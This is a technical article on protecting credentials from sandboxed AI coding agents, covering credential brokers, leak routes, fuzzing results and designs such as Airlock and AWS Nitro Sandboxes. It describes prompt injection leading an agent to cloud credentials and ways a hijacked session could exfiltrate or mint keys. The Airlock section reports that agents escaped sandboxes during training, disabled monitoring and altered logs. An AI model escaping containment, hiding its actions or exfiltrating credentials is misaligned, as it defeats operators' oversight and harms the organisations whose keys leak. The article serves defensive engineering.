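In May 2026, Docker wrote that with custom secrets, "the agent never sees the real secret". But its current page warns that filtering "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden", because a service might, for example, split the secret across separate fields. No list of encodings can cover everything a service might do to a string. Varlock advises treating masking as a second line of defence and giving the broker a credential only for services that the operator trusts not to return it.

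### A credential in the wrong request

The broker's settings can allow a credential to be sent to the wrong host. Box accepts only exact host names for a secret, while Docker also accepts patterns such as `**.example.com`, which covers every subdomain. If a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, a pattern like this could send the credential to other customers' sites. Before version 0.51.0, Docker's proxy also substituted some custom secrets that had no destination host. In that version, Docker (2026) stopped the proxy from substituting them and told users to add a host.

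The credential can also leak if the broker lets a service choose where to send it. A private container registry, for example, often directs clients to log in at a different address. If the broker sent the credential to any address the registry named, a hostile registry could collect it by naming its own server. Docker's proxy accepts login addresses on the registry's own host and a few well-known pairings of registry and login address. The user must approve any other address, and the host and path must then match the approved ones exactly.

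An unencrypted request could expose the credential to anyone on the network path. Docker forwards such requests without adding a credential. Varlock adds one only if the server has a certificate from a publicly trusted authority.

Sometimes the broker sends the right credential to the right service but leaves another credential in the same request. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a collection of vulnerability records, describes such a flaw, published in October 2026. Docker's proxy removed a credential supplied by the session only if it recognised the value as one of its own dummies. Code in the sandbox could therefore add a credential for an attacker's account in a second authentication header, and some services would have used that account for the request. The attacker would have gained the data in the request but not the developer's key. The record doesn't name a fixed version. E2B's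 proxy replaces any header with the same name as the one it adds, but that rule alone wouldn't catch a credential in a header with a different name.

A credential can also leak when it is sent into the sandbox instead of staying outside, as Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains. When customers connected to a sandbox with Daytona's command-line program or software library, their API credential went to a process inside the sandbox, which kept it in memory. Because Daytona's default image let any user become administrator without a password, anyone with a shell in the sandbox could read the credential. They could then act as the account that had launched the sandbox and access the organisation's other sandboxes.

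A researcher reported the flaw on 9 April, and within five hours Daytona's proxy was removing the credential before requests entered the sandbox. Daytona saw no sign of theft but couldn't rule it out, since a thief's requests would have looked like the customer's own. It told affected customers to replace their keys. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped, because the platform itself delivered the credential to the guest.

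NVIDIA's OpenShell also had a flaw in the proxy that handles its model calls. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-65085 Detail*, the proxy could encode its output incorrectly, which might disclose information or let an attacker alter data. It is unclear from the description whether that information included credentials.

### Secrets already in the project

A broker can't protect a copy of the key that is already in the project's files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories The 29 Million Secret Problem* cites GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, which counted about 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025. The rate in AI-assisted code was about double the average. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, since people who use it may write different kinds of software, but the article describes a plausible mechanism. An agent connecting a program to a service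 opens the project's `.env` file to find the key's name, and the key itself enters the model's context. The agent may then copy it into a configuration file, a test or a commit.

Box leaves common credential files out of the workspace and rejects any file that contains the session's own token, but it can't detect a secret it hasn't been given. For example, a database password pasted into an ordinary source file would still reach the agent.

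Git history is harder to clean because it keeps every committed version of a file. A key that someone committed by mistake and deleted the next day is still there. Box leaves out the `.git` directory, but in the failing-test session the agent can read the repository on GitHub, so it could download the same history through the broker. The only reliable defence is to revoke any key that has ever been committed.

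Files can also enter the workspace by accident during a session. Docker's command for copying files between the host and a sandbox didn't properly check where links in a shared folder led. According to stack.watch, a malicious sandbox could exploit this so that when the user later copied files, the command brought in a host file from outside that folder, possibly one containing credentials. Docker's version 0.51.0 blocks such links.

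A secret in the workspace is then only as safe as the network filter. Lyons (2026) reported in *Even Claude agrees* a flaw in how Claude Code's filter read host names. The flaw, since fixed, could have let an attacker send credentials from the sandbox to any server.

### Environment variables and images

Convenience features can put a real key in the sandbox alongside the placeholder. On 24 July 2026, Docker added SSH login to its sandboxes. These logins also copied environment variables from the developer's machine into the sandbox, including `GH_TOKEN` and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. Docker (2026) released a fix five days later, and users must now name any variable they want to pass on. The next release, on 6 August, fixed a similar problem in which SSH sessions from the Claude Desktop app exposed the app's login tokens inside the sandbox.

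In an earlier test version, Docker deliberately put a registry login in a configuration file inside the sandbox so that the agent could download private container images. Docker's current documentation describes a safer arrangement, in which the credential stays on the host and the proxy adds it to the registry's login request.

The image that a microVM starts from may also contain a key. Developers build container images in layers, and deleting a file in a later layer leaves it in the earlier one. Box merges the layers and applies the deletions before the guest starts, which removes deleted keys but not keys still in the final image. Ghosh doesn't describe any search of the image for known secrets, but Box accepts only public images, so any key in one is already exposed.

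### Cloud metadata services

The session can get credentials from a metadata service, either for the microVM's own cloud identity or, if the broker forwards the request, for the host's. Masking doesn't help, because the broker looks for credentials it already has and the metadata service creates new ones.

Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* describes how untrusted text in a GitHub issue could lead a coding agent to such a cloud identity. The agent could get the credential from the machine running the project's automation and use it to reach the company's Google Cloud project, even though each part of the system was working as configured.

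The best defence is to give the machine no cloud identity, or one with almost no permissions. A broker that refuses metadata addresses needs a full list of them, because cloud providers don't all use the same one. Box's list has at least five, including one IPv6 address.

### Services that issue new keys

Some services let a client use one credential to create another. GitHub, for example, lets a repository's administrators register a deploy key, an SSH key that gives access to that repository. If the failing-test session's token had administrator rights, the attacker could register their own key through the broker. The original token would never leave the host, but the attacker's key would keep working after minute 60, until someone noticed and removed it. Cloud accounts carry the same risk if a session's temporary role is allowed to create permanent keys.

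The simplest defence is a token that can't manage keys, users or permissions. A broker that checks each request's method and path can also block requests that create credentials. Box can't do this because its rules apply to whole hosts. If a service returned a new key in its reply, Box would pass it to the guest, since it masks only the secrets it already holds. After a session, the operator can check the service's list of keys for unrecognised ones.

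An OAuth sign-in always returns new credentials, so a broker that handles sign-ins has to recognise the replies and mask the tokens in them. Docker's proxy does this unless `passthrough` is enabled in an agent's settings, which sends the real tokens into the sandbox.

The masking also had a flaw, which stack.watch dates to October 2026. The proxy ignored capitalization in host names when routing requests, but not when choosing which replies to mask, so a request could reach the real sign-in service and get an unmasked reply. If the user then completed the sign-in, the sandbox could receive an access token and a refresh token, which a client uses to get more access tokens. The record doesn't list a fixed version for this flaw either.

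For 2026, stack.watch lists 12 flaws in Docker Sandboxes, including both of Docker's October flaws. A company that looks for flaws and publishes them will have a longer list, so the total doesn't show that Docker's product is worse than others.

### What the tests of Tracekit Box found

Ghosh gives the most detailed public account of testing a broker of this kind. The 13 end-to-end checks used real Firecracker microVMs on a rented GitHub machine with hardware virtualisation, and all passed. They took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the image and starting the guest. Box's developers repeat them whenever the code changes.

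All 13 passed, but only four deal directly with the leaks described here. They confirmed that:

- the project's `.env` file and `.git` directory were missing from the guest;
- the proxy refused a request to a cloud metadata address;
- a test server received the real secret in the right header, while the guest had only the placeholder;
- the proxy blocked the placeholder in a different header.

The other nine checks covered running commands, reaching ordinary sites, confirming that the guest had no network card, and returning and recording the agent's work. The test server only confirmed that the secret was correct, so none of the 13 checks involved a service that repeated the secret in its reply. Each check covered only one example, such as one metadata address in its usual form.

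Ghosh tested the other forms by fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. Ghosh used 15 fuzz targets, each with a rule that had to hold for every input. In one, the proxy received replies containing secrets in several encodings, cut into pieces at any point. The masked reply had to be the same length as the original and contain none of the secrets.

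Fuzzing produced nine findings, and the developers fixed them all. Five involved secrets:

| What went wrong | What could have leaked | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy misread the destination in one unusual form of request | The real credential, to another site | Refuse such requests |
| The proxy didn't mask replies with certain status codes | A secret that the service repeated | Return an error instead |
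| The text that replaced a secret could combine with the characters around it | The same secret, put back together | Use replacement text that can't form part of a secret |
| One secret contained another, and the reply arrived in pieces | Parts of the longer secret | Correct the masking |
| An error message quoted a badly written setting | Part of a key that the developer had pasted in | Check the setting first and never quote it |

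Ghosh considers the first the most serious. The session had a connection to an approved site, but a request sent over that connection could name a different site. The software library that Box used to read requests didn't recognise the second name as a host, so the request passed Box's check and the proxy added the real credential. If the approved site's front-end server forwarded requests according to the name inside them, it could have sent the credential to the other site. Box's log would have listed only the approved site.

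The danger from this flaw therefore depended on the service. A site that ignored the second name would have kept the credential, so a test against that site alone might have missed the problem.

In the second, third and fourth findings, the leak also needed a service that repeated the secret. The last finding was different because the error appeared on the host, where the key could have ended up in a terminal or log. Of the four findings that didn't involve secrets, two were gaps in the list of refused addresses, one was the patch error involving `dev/null`, and one could have made the log wrong about which program had run.

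Six of the nine findings were in the proxy. One of them, the error with overlapping secrets, appeared only when the same fuzzing tests ran again after the main round. This suggests there may be more to find, and Box's developers now run every fuzz target each night. Reviewers separately reported other problems, including the proxy's failure to mask some doubly encoded copies of a secret.

The most important missing test is still one in which a capable agent tries to get a key out. Ghosh lists this as future work. Unlike a fixed check, which tries one known route, an agent can read an error message, change its approach and combine several small weaknesses. There is also little evidence from real services. In the published demonstration, Box used a real GitHub token in only one request.

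### Testing each service

An operator can test a service before trusting it with a real session. For the failing-test session, the operator creates a temporary GitHub token with the same permissions as the real one, gives it to the broker, and works inside the microVM as the agent would.

- Make requests that succeed and requests that fail, then search the replies for the token, including encoded copies.
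- Send the placeholder to a server that the operator controls, directly and through a redirect, and confirm that the real token never arrives there.
- Search the project, its history, the environment and the image for the token and for any other keys.
- Try to create a new key with the session's access, and confirm that either the broker or GitHub refuses.

The model API key needs its own tests, because its provider has different error messages, redirects and ways of creating keys. A capable agent that knows what the temporary token looks like could then search for routes the operator hadn't considered. The tests also need repeating whenever the broker or a service changes. Docker's SSH feature, for example, opened a new route for keys into sandboxes whose proxy was already hiding them.

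## What happens if the virtual machine, the host or the broker is broken into?

The protection described so far depends on the attacker staying inside the microVM and out of the broker. Suppose the attacker who took over the failing-test session at minute 12 finds a bug in the VMM or KVM and has root on the host by minute 30. What they gain depends mostly on where the broker runs.

### Where the broker runs

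In Tracekit Box, the broker is a process on the same host as the microVM. An attacker with root on the host can read any process's memory, and so gets the GitHub token, the model API key and the credentials of every other session whose broker runs there. All of these keep working after minute 60, until someone revokes them. This may be acceptable on a developer's laptop, which usually holds the developer's own logins already. It is much worse on a server that runs sessions for many people.

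If the broker runs on another machine, an attacker who controls the host finds no raw credentials there to copy. But they can read the memory of every other ordinary microVM on the host, including any token or certificate that identifies a session to the broker. They can then send requests as any of those sessions, and the broker will add credentials to any request the policy permits. This access doesn't end at minute 60, because each new session that starts on the host gives the attacker another set of permissions. The operator therefore has to take the whole host out of service.

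The separation also fails if the host's own cloud role can read the vault behind the broker, even when the broker runs on another machine. Anjuna, which sells software for running programs in protected virtual machines, gives the example of an application that reads its secrets using its cloud server's role. An attacker who breaks into the server gets the same permissions and can take the secrets.

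Unikraft puts the broker in its own microVM, called a shield, which filters the sandbox's traffic and holds the credentials. If the two microVMs share a host, a bug in the sandbox's VMM might give the attacker only a confined process that can't access the shield. A bug in KVM would probably expose both microVMs.

Another approach is to give each session its own cloud server, so that if code escapes the agent's environment, no other session is running on the same operating system. Trickest's *Why We Built a Slower Sandbox* argues for this but warns that credentials, network access and the services that manage the sandboxes remain separate problems.

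### How many credentials each failure exposes

Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions at once, 20 on each of 50 hosts, and each session has its own GitHub token and model API key. That makes 2,000 credentials.

| Where the brokers run | Attacker escapes to one host | Attacker breaks into one broker |
|---|---|---|
| One per session, on the session's host | Copies 40 credentials | Copies 2 |
| One per host, on that host | Copies 40 | Copies 40 |
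| One per session, on other machines | Copies none, but can act as 20 sessions | Copies 2 |
| One for the whole company, on its own machine | Copies none, but can act as 20 sessions | Copies 2,000 |

The third layout looks best, but its per-session brokers usually get their credentials from a vault that holds all 2,000. The vault is less exposed than a shared broker because it never interprets a session's web traffic, which the flaws in Box's proxy showed to be dangerous. With one broker per session, the code that reads hostile input has access to only two credentials. For this to work, the vault must let each broker fetch only its own session's credentials, and the brokers must be isolated from each other.

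These counts are only a rough measure of the damage. Many companies would use one model key for all their sessions, so a break-in at any broker would mean replacing that key everywhere. A single credential can also give an attacker more access than all the others combined. The private key of a GitHub App, for example, can mint tokens for every repository where the company has installed the app. That key belongs in the vault or in a separate minting service, so that the brokers receive only the tokens.

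### LiteLLM and the case for a central store

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives a company's programs one address for many model providers and holds the keys to all of them. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of its Python package, which stole credentials from machines that installed them. Because the malicious code arrived as a software update, the attackers didn't have to escape from a sandbox or find a bug in how the gateway read requests.

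The table above does not cover attacks through a malicious release of the broker software. If 1,000 per-session brokers install the same malicious release, the attacker gets into all of them, so dividing the credentials among them achieves little. Installing only versions that someone has checked helps more, as does letting each broker connect only to the services it handles, which makes stolen keys harder to send out.

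The download count for a malicious release is a poor guide to how many keys the attackers took. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, often on machines with no valuable keys, while one production gateway might hold dozens. A better estimate would need records of which installations ran the malicious code, which keys it could read there and what it sent out.

The usual argument for keeping keys in a central store, despite the concentrated risk, is that it is easier to guard than scattered keys. The operator has one system to patch, one log to watch and, after a break-in, a list of the keys to replace. At the healthcare company in *Caging the Agents*, where the keys were scattered, an audit had to find them before anyone could replace them.

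This is a good argument for keeping an inventory and a vault in one place, but a weaker one for sending every session's traffic through one process that has all the keys in memory. A central vault with small brokers in front of it keeps most of the benefit, because the operator can still rotate and revoke keys centrally. However, this requires many more brokers, and an operator who can't keep them all up to date may be safer with one well-maintained gateway.

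### How far to rely on one boundary

According to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), reviews of recent incidents show that determined agents can escape from processes, containers and virtual machines. The paper cites an OpenAI report that several agents escaped from different sandboxes during training. Later audits found that some agents had also disabled monitoring and altered logs to hide their actions. Trail of Bits has also reported escapes from QEMU/KVM virtual machines.

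None of this gives an escape rate for a small, jailed and fully patched VMM such as Firecracker, because QEMU is far larger and some of the other sandboxes were weaker or wrongly configured. But a company that runs many sessions needs the rate to be extremely low. If, for illustration, the chance of an escape were one in a million per session and escapes were independent, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would have about a 31% chance of at least one escape in a year. Real escapes would not be independent, because an exploit that works once will work on every host with the same unpatched software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison showed that a product can go a long time without security fixes.

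It is therefore reasonable to rely on a microVM to stop most attacks, but not to make it the only barrier protecting every credential a company owns. A second boundary helps most if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. Two microVMs on one host both depend on KVM, whereas an attacker would have to break into a broker on another machine separately. The log should also be kept behind the second boundary.

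### Airlock: two confidential virtual machines

A host can normally read its guests' memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware prevent this and also hide the guest's processor state. Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft use two of these machines for each agent. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other, the Airlock machine, runs the broker, which they call the supervisor. Both can run on the same physical computer because neither depends on the host to keep it safe.

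The design builds on NVIDIA's OpenShell and uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. The agent's machine has only a socket device and a file-system device, with no independent network card or disk. The Airlock machine serves both devices through memory that the firmware maps only into these two machines. The firmware also stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, and nobody can change these rules while the machines are running.

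When the agent calls GitHub, a helper process in its machine catches the call and forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor applies the policy, swaps in the real credential as other brokers do, and connects to GitHub from the Airlock machine's own network card. An attacker with root in the agent's machine can remove the helper and write any request, but the request still has to go to the supervisor, which treats everything it receives as untrusted.

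The same applies to files. The agent's whole file system is a folder in the Airlock machine. That machine checks each request to open, change or delete a file there and refuses to follow links that lead out of the folder.

#### What has to be trusted

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the agent's machine, including its kernel, and that the host's operating system, hypervisor and VMM may be malicious too. The two may even cooperate. The design still trusts:

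- the processor and its firmware, including 629 lines that Airlock adds to the part that manages confidential machines;
- everything in the Airlock machine, including its Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines, the software behind the two devices and the audit service;
- the user, to choose sensible policies and supply the credentials over an authenticated connection.

Anyone relying on the set-up also needs to check that the right software started. They do this through attestation, in which the firmware signs a statement containing hashes of what it loaded. In Airlock, the statement also covers which machine the supervisor is paired with and what memory they share. Attestation doesn't show that an agent is honest, or that no attacker has taken over the software since it started.

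The main weakness is probably the software in the Airlock machine that handles the agent's requests. The file-system part alone has about 2,200 lines of new code, and an attacker can send it any input. Firecracker avoids this risk by not sharing folders with the guest, but Airlock shares them so that it can check individual files. A serious bug in the request-handling software could let an attacker into the machine that holds the credentials, but would expose only the credentials kept there.

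#### The four guarantees

If the trusted parts hold, Airlock guarantees four things:

1. File and network requests remain subject to the policy, even after an attacker takes over the agent's machine.
2. The agent's machine can't read the credentials directly, and the supervisor uses them only for requests that the policy approves.
3. The host can't read or change what passes between the two machines, or pretend to be one of them.
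4. The attacker can't alter or prevent the audit log. If they later take over the Airlock machine too, the earlier entries remain intact.

The fourth guarantee, unlike the others, survives a break-in at the broker. Airlock sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. A new HTTPS connection has to wait until the ledger has its record. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS queries don't wait, so an attacker who takes over the Airlock machine could erase the last few seconds of those records and add false ones from then on. The ledger would help investigators find out what happened before the break-in, but it would not stop the attacker from using the credentials afterwards.

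If the agent found a way to the network that avoids the Airlock machine, it could send out source code, but it still wouldn't have the credentials.

#### What Airlock leaves out

The guarantees don't cover physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, or attempts to stop the system from working. The host schedules both machines, so it can delay or halt them. Stored files need separate protection, because someone who controls the disk might otherwise restore an old version. Airlock reduces but does not eliminate the hidden channels through which an agent and a malicious host could pass information.

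For the failing-test session, the most important exclusion is misuse of authorised services. The attacker can still push a malicious commit to `fix-test`, because the policy allows the push. GitHub could also include the token in a reply. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by binding tokens to a private key.

### What the prototype costs

No commercial processor with Arm's confidential-computing features was available when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock. They checked that it worked in an emulator and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a development board that imitates the missing features in software, so the timings are approximate. They base their case for its security on the design and did not test it by having a capable agent attack it.

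They give the overall cost as less than 15% on file performance and on delays for small messages, with network bandwidth falling by half or more. The detailed results compare Airlock with OpenShell or similar software running in a single confidential machine:

| Measurement | One machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
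| Bandwidth between agent and supervisor | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Most file operations | Baseline | Up to 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | Baseline | 2.5 times the delay, 35% lower throughput |
| Average agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the ledger |

Very small messages were slightly faster with Airlock. Writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue slowed by much more than 15%, which would matter for a session that runs a database in its tests.

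The loss of bandwidth affects the link between the two machines, which still carried at least 4.1 gigabits a second. The board's network card handles only 2.5, so downloads from the internet would reach the card's limit first.

The task times come from running 12 benchmark tasks six times in each set-up, with OpenClaw as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the model. Airlock added 33% to the time spent on local work, such as running commands and reading files, but the whole task took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Recording connections in the ledger added another 4%, or about a quarter of a second for each new HTTPS connection. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, and the number of steps varied from run to run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

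Airlock also takes resources away from the agent. On the board, the second machine used one of three processor cores and 1 of 3 GB of memory. A server could spare that much more easily, but would need a second machine for every agent.

Abdollahi and colleagues expect the design to suit NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt processors. Adapting it to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation. Another possibility is to run the policy checks and hold the credentials on a network card with its own processor, so that the broker would be close to the agent but would not share a processor with it.

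### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Amazon already sells a product, Nitro Sandboxes, that uses some of the same ideas. AWS says the sandboxes give each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine, with "zero operator access, and cryptographic attestation". Cross (2026) reports in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* that they launched on 9 November 2026. They work with EKS and ECS, Amazon's two services for running containers.

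A customer rents a virtual server, called the parent, and starts sandboxes that use part of its processor and memory. The sandboxes run beside the parent rather than inside it (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*). Amazon's Nitro hypervisor separates them from the parent and from each other. An agent that takes over its sandbox's kernel would therefore have to get past the hypervisor or attack the parent through the sandbox's connections to it.

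There are two modes. The isolated mode protects the parent and the other sandboxes from a compromised sandbox, but relies on the parent being trustworthy. The confidential mode also protects the sandbox from whoever administers the parent, and can make the release of a secret depend on attestation.

According to AWS's documentation, a program using Nitro Enclaves or NitroTPM can send the AWS Key Management Service (KMS) a signed attestation document that includes a public key. KMS checks that the document is genuine and encrypts its response with that key, so someone who intercepts the response can't read it without the matching private key. With Nitro Enclaves, the customer can also have KMS refuse requests unless the software's measurements match an approved set (AWS, *What is Nitro Enclaves?*). Cross describes the same kind of check for confidential sandboxes.

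This addresses the weakness in Anjuna's example. An attacker with root on the parent could use the parent's cloud role to contact KMS but couldn't produce a valid attestation document for the approved software, so KMS would refuse the request.

Attestation protects a secret from the host but not from the agent. If the failing-test session ran in a confidential sandbox and KMS released the GitHub token into it, the attacker could read the token at minute 12, as any program in the sandbox could. Attestation would not prevent this, because the sandbox would have started with the approved software and the planted issue would have taken over the agent afterwards. Airlock avoids this problem by keeping the supervisor and the agent in separate machines.

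A customer could build something similar by running the agent in one sandbox and the broker in another, with the broker in confidential mode. KMS would release the credentials only to the approved broker software, and neither the agent nor the parent's administrator could read them. The customer would still need to supply the broker, its policy and a tamper-resistant log. They would also need to force the agent's traffic through the broker because, as Cross notes, the sandbox doesn't restrict outgoing connections. If the parent enforces the restrictions, an attacker who controls it could remove them, whereas Airlock's firmware would keep the agent's machine from using the host as a way out.

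Nitro Sandboxes have the advantage of running on hardware that customers can rent now, and Vaughan-Nichols points to Nitro's use in production since 2017. That record is encouraging, but it comes mostly from separating whole servers, and the sandboxes add new software for starting and connecting smaller machines. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes Amazon's work on formally verifying the Nitro hypervisor, which means proving mathematically that it has certain properties. Such a proof could give good reason to trust the isolation it covers, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the customer's broker.

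The sandboxes add no charge beyond the usual cost of the server, but they may need a larger server. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists a maximum of five sandboxes per virtual processor, no direct access to graphics processors, and half the computing power on servers whose cores normally run two threads at once. Giving every agent its own broker sandbox would also double the number of sandboxes that count toward the limit of five per virtual processor.
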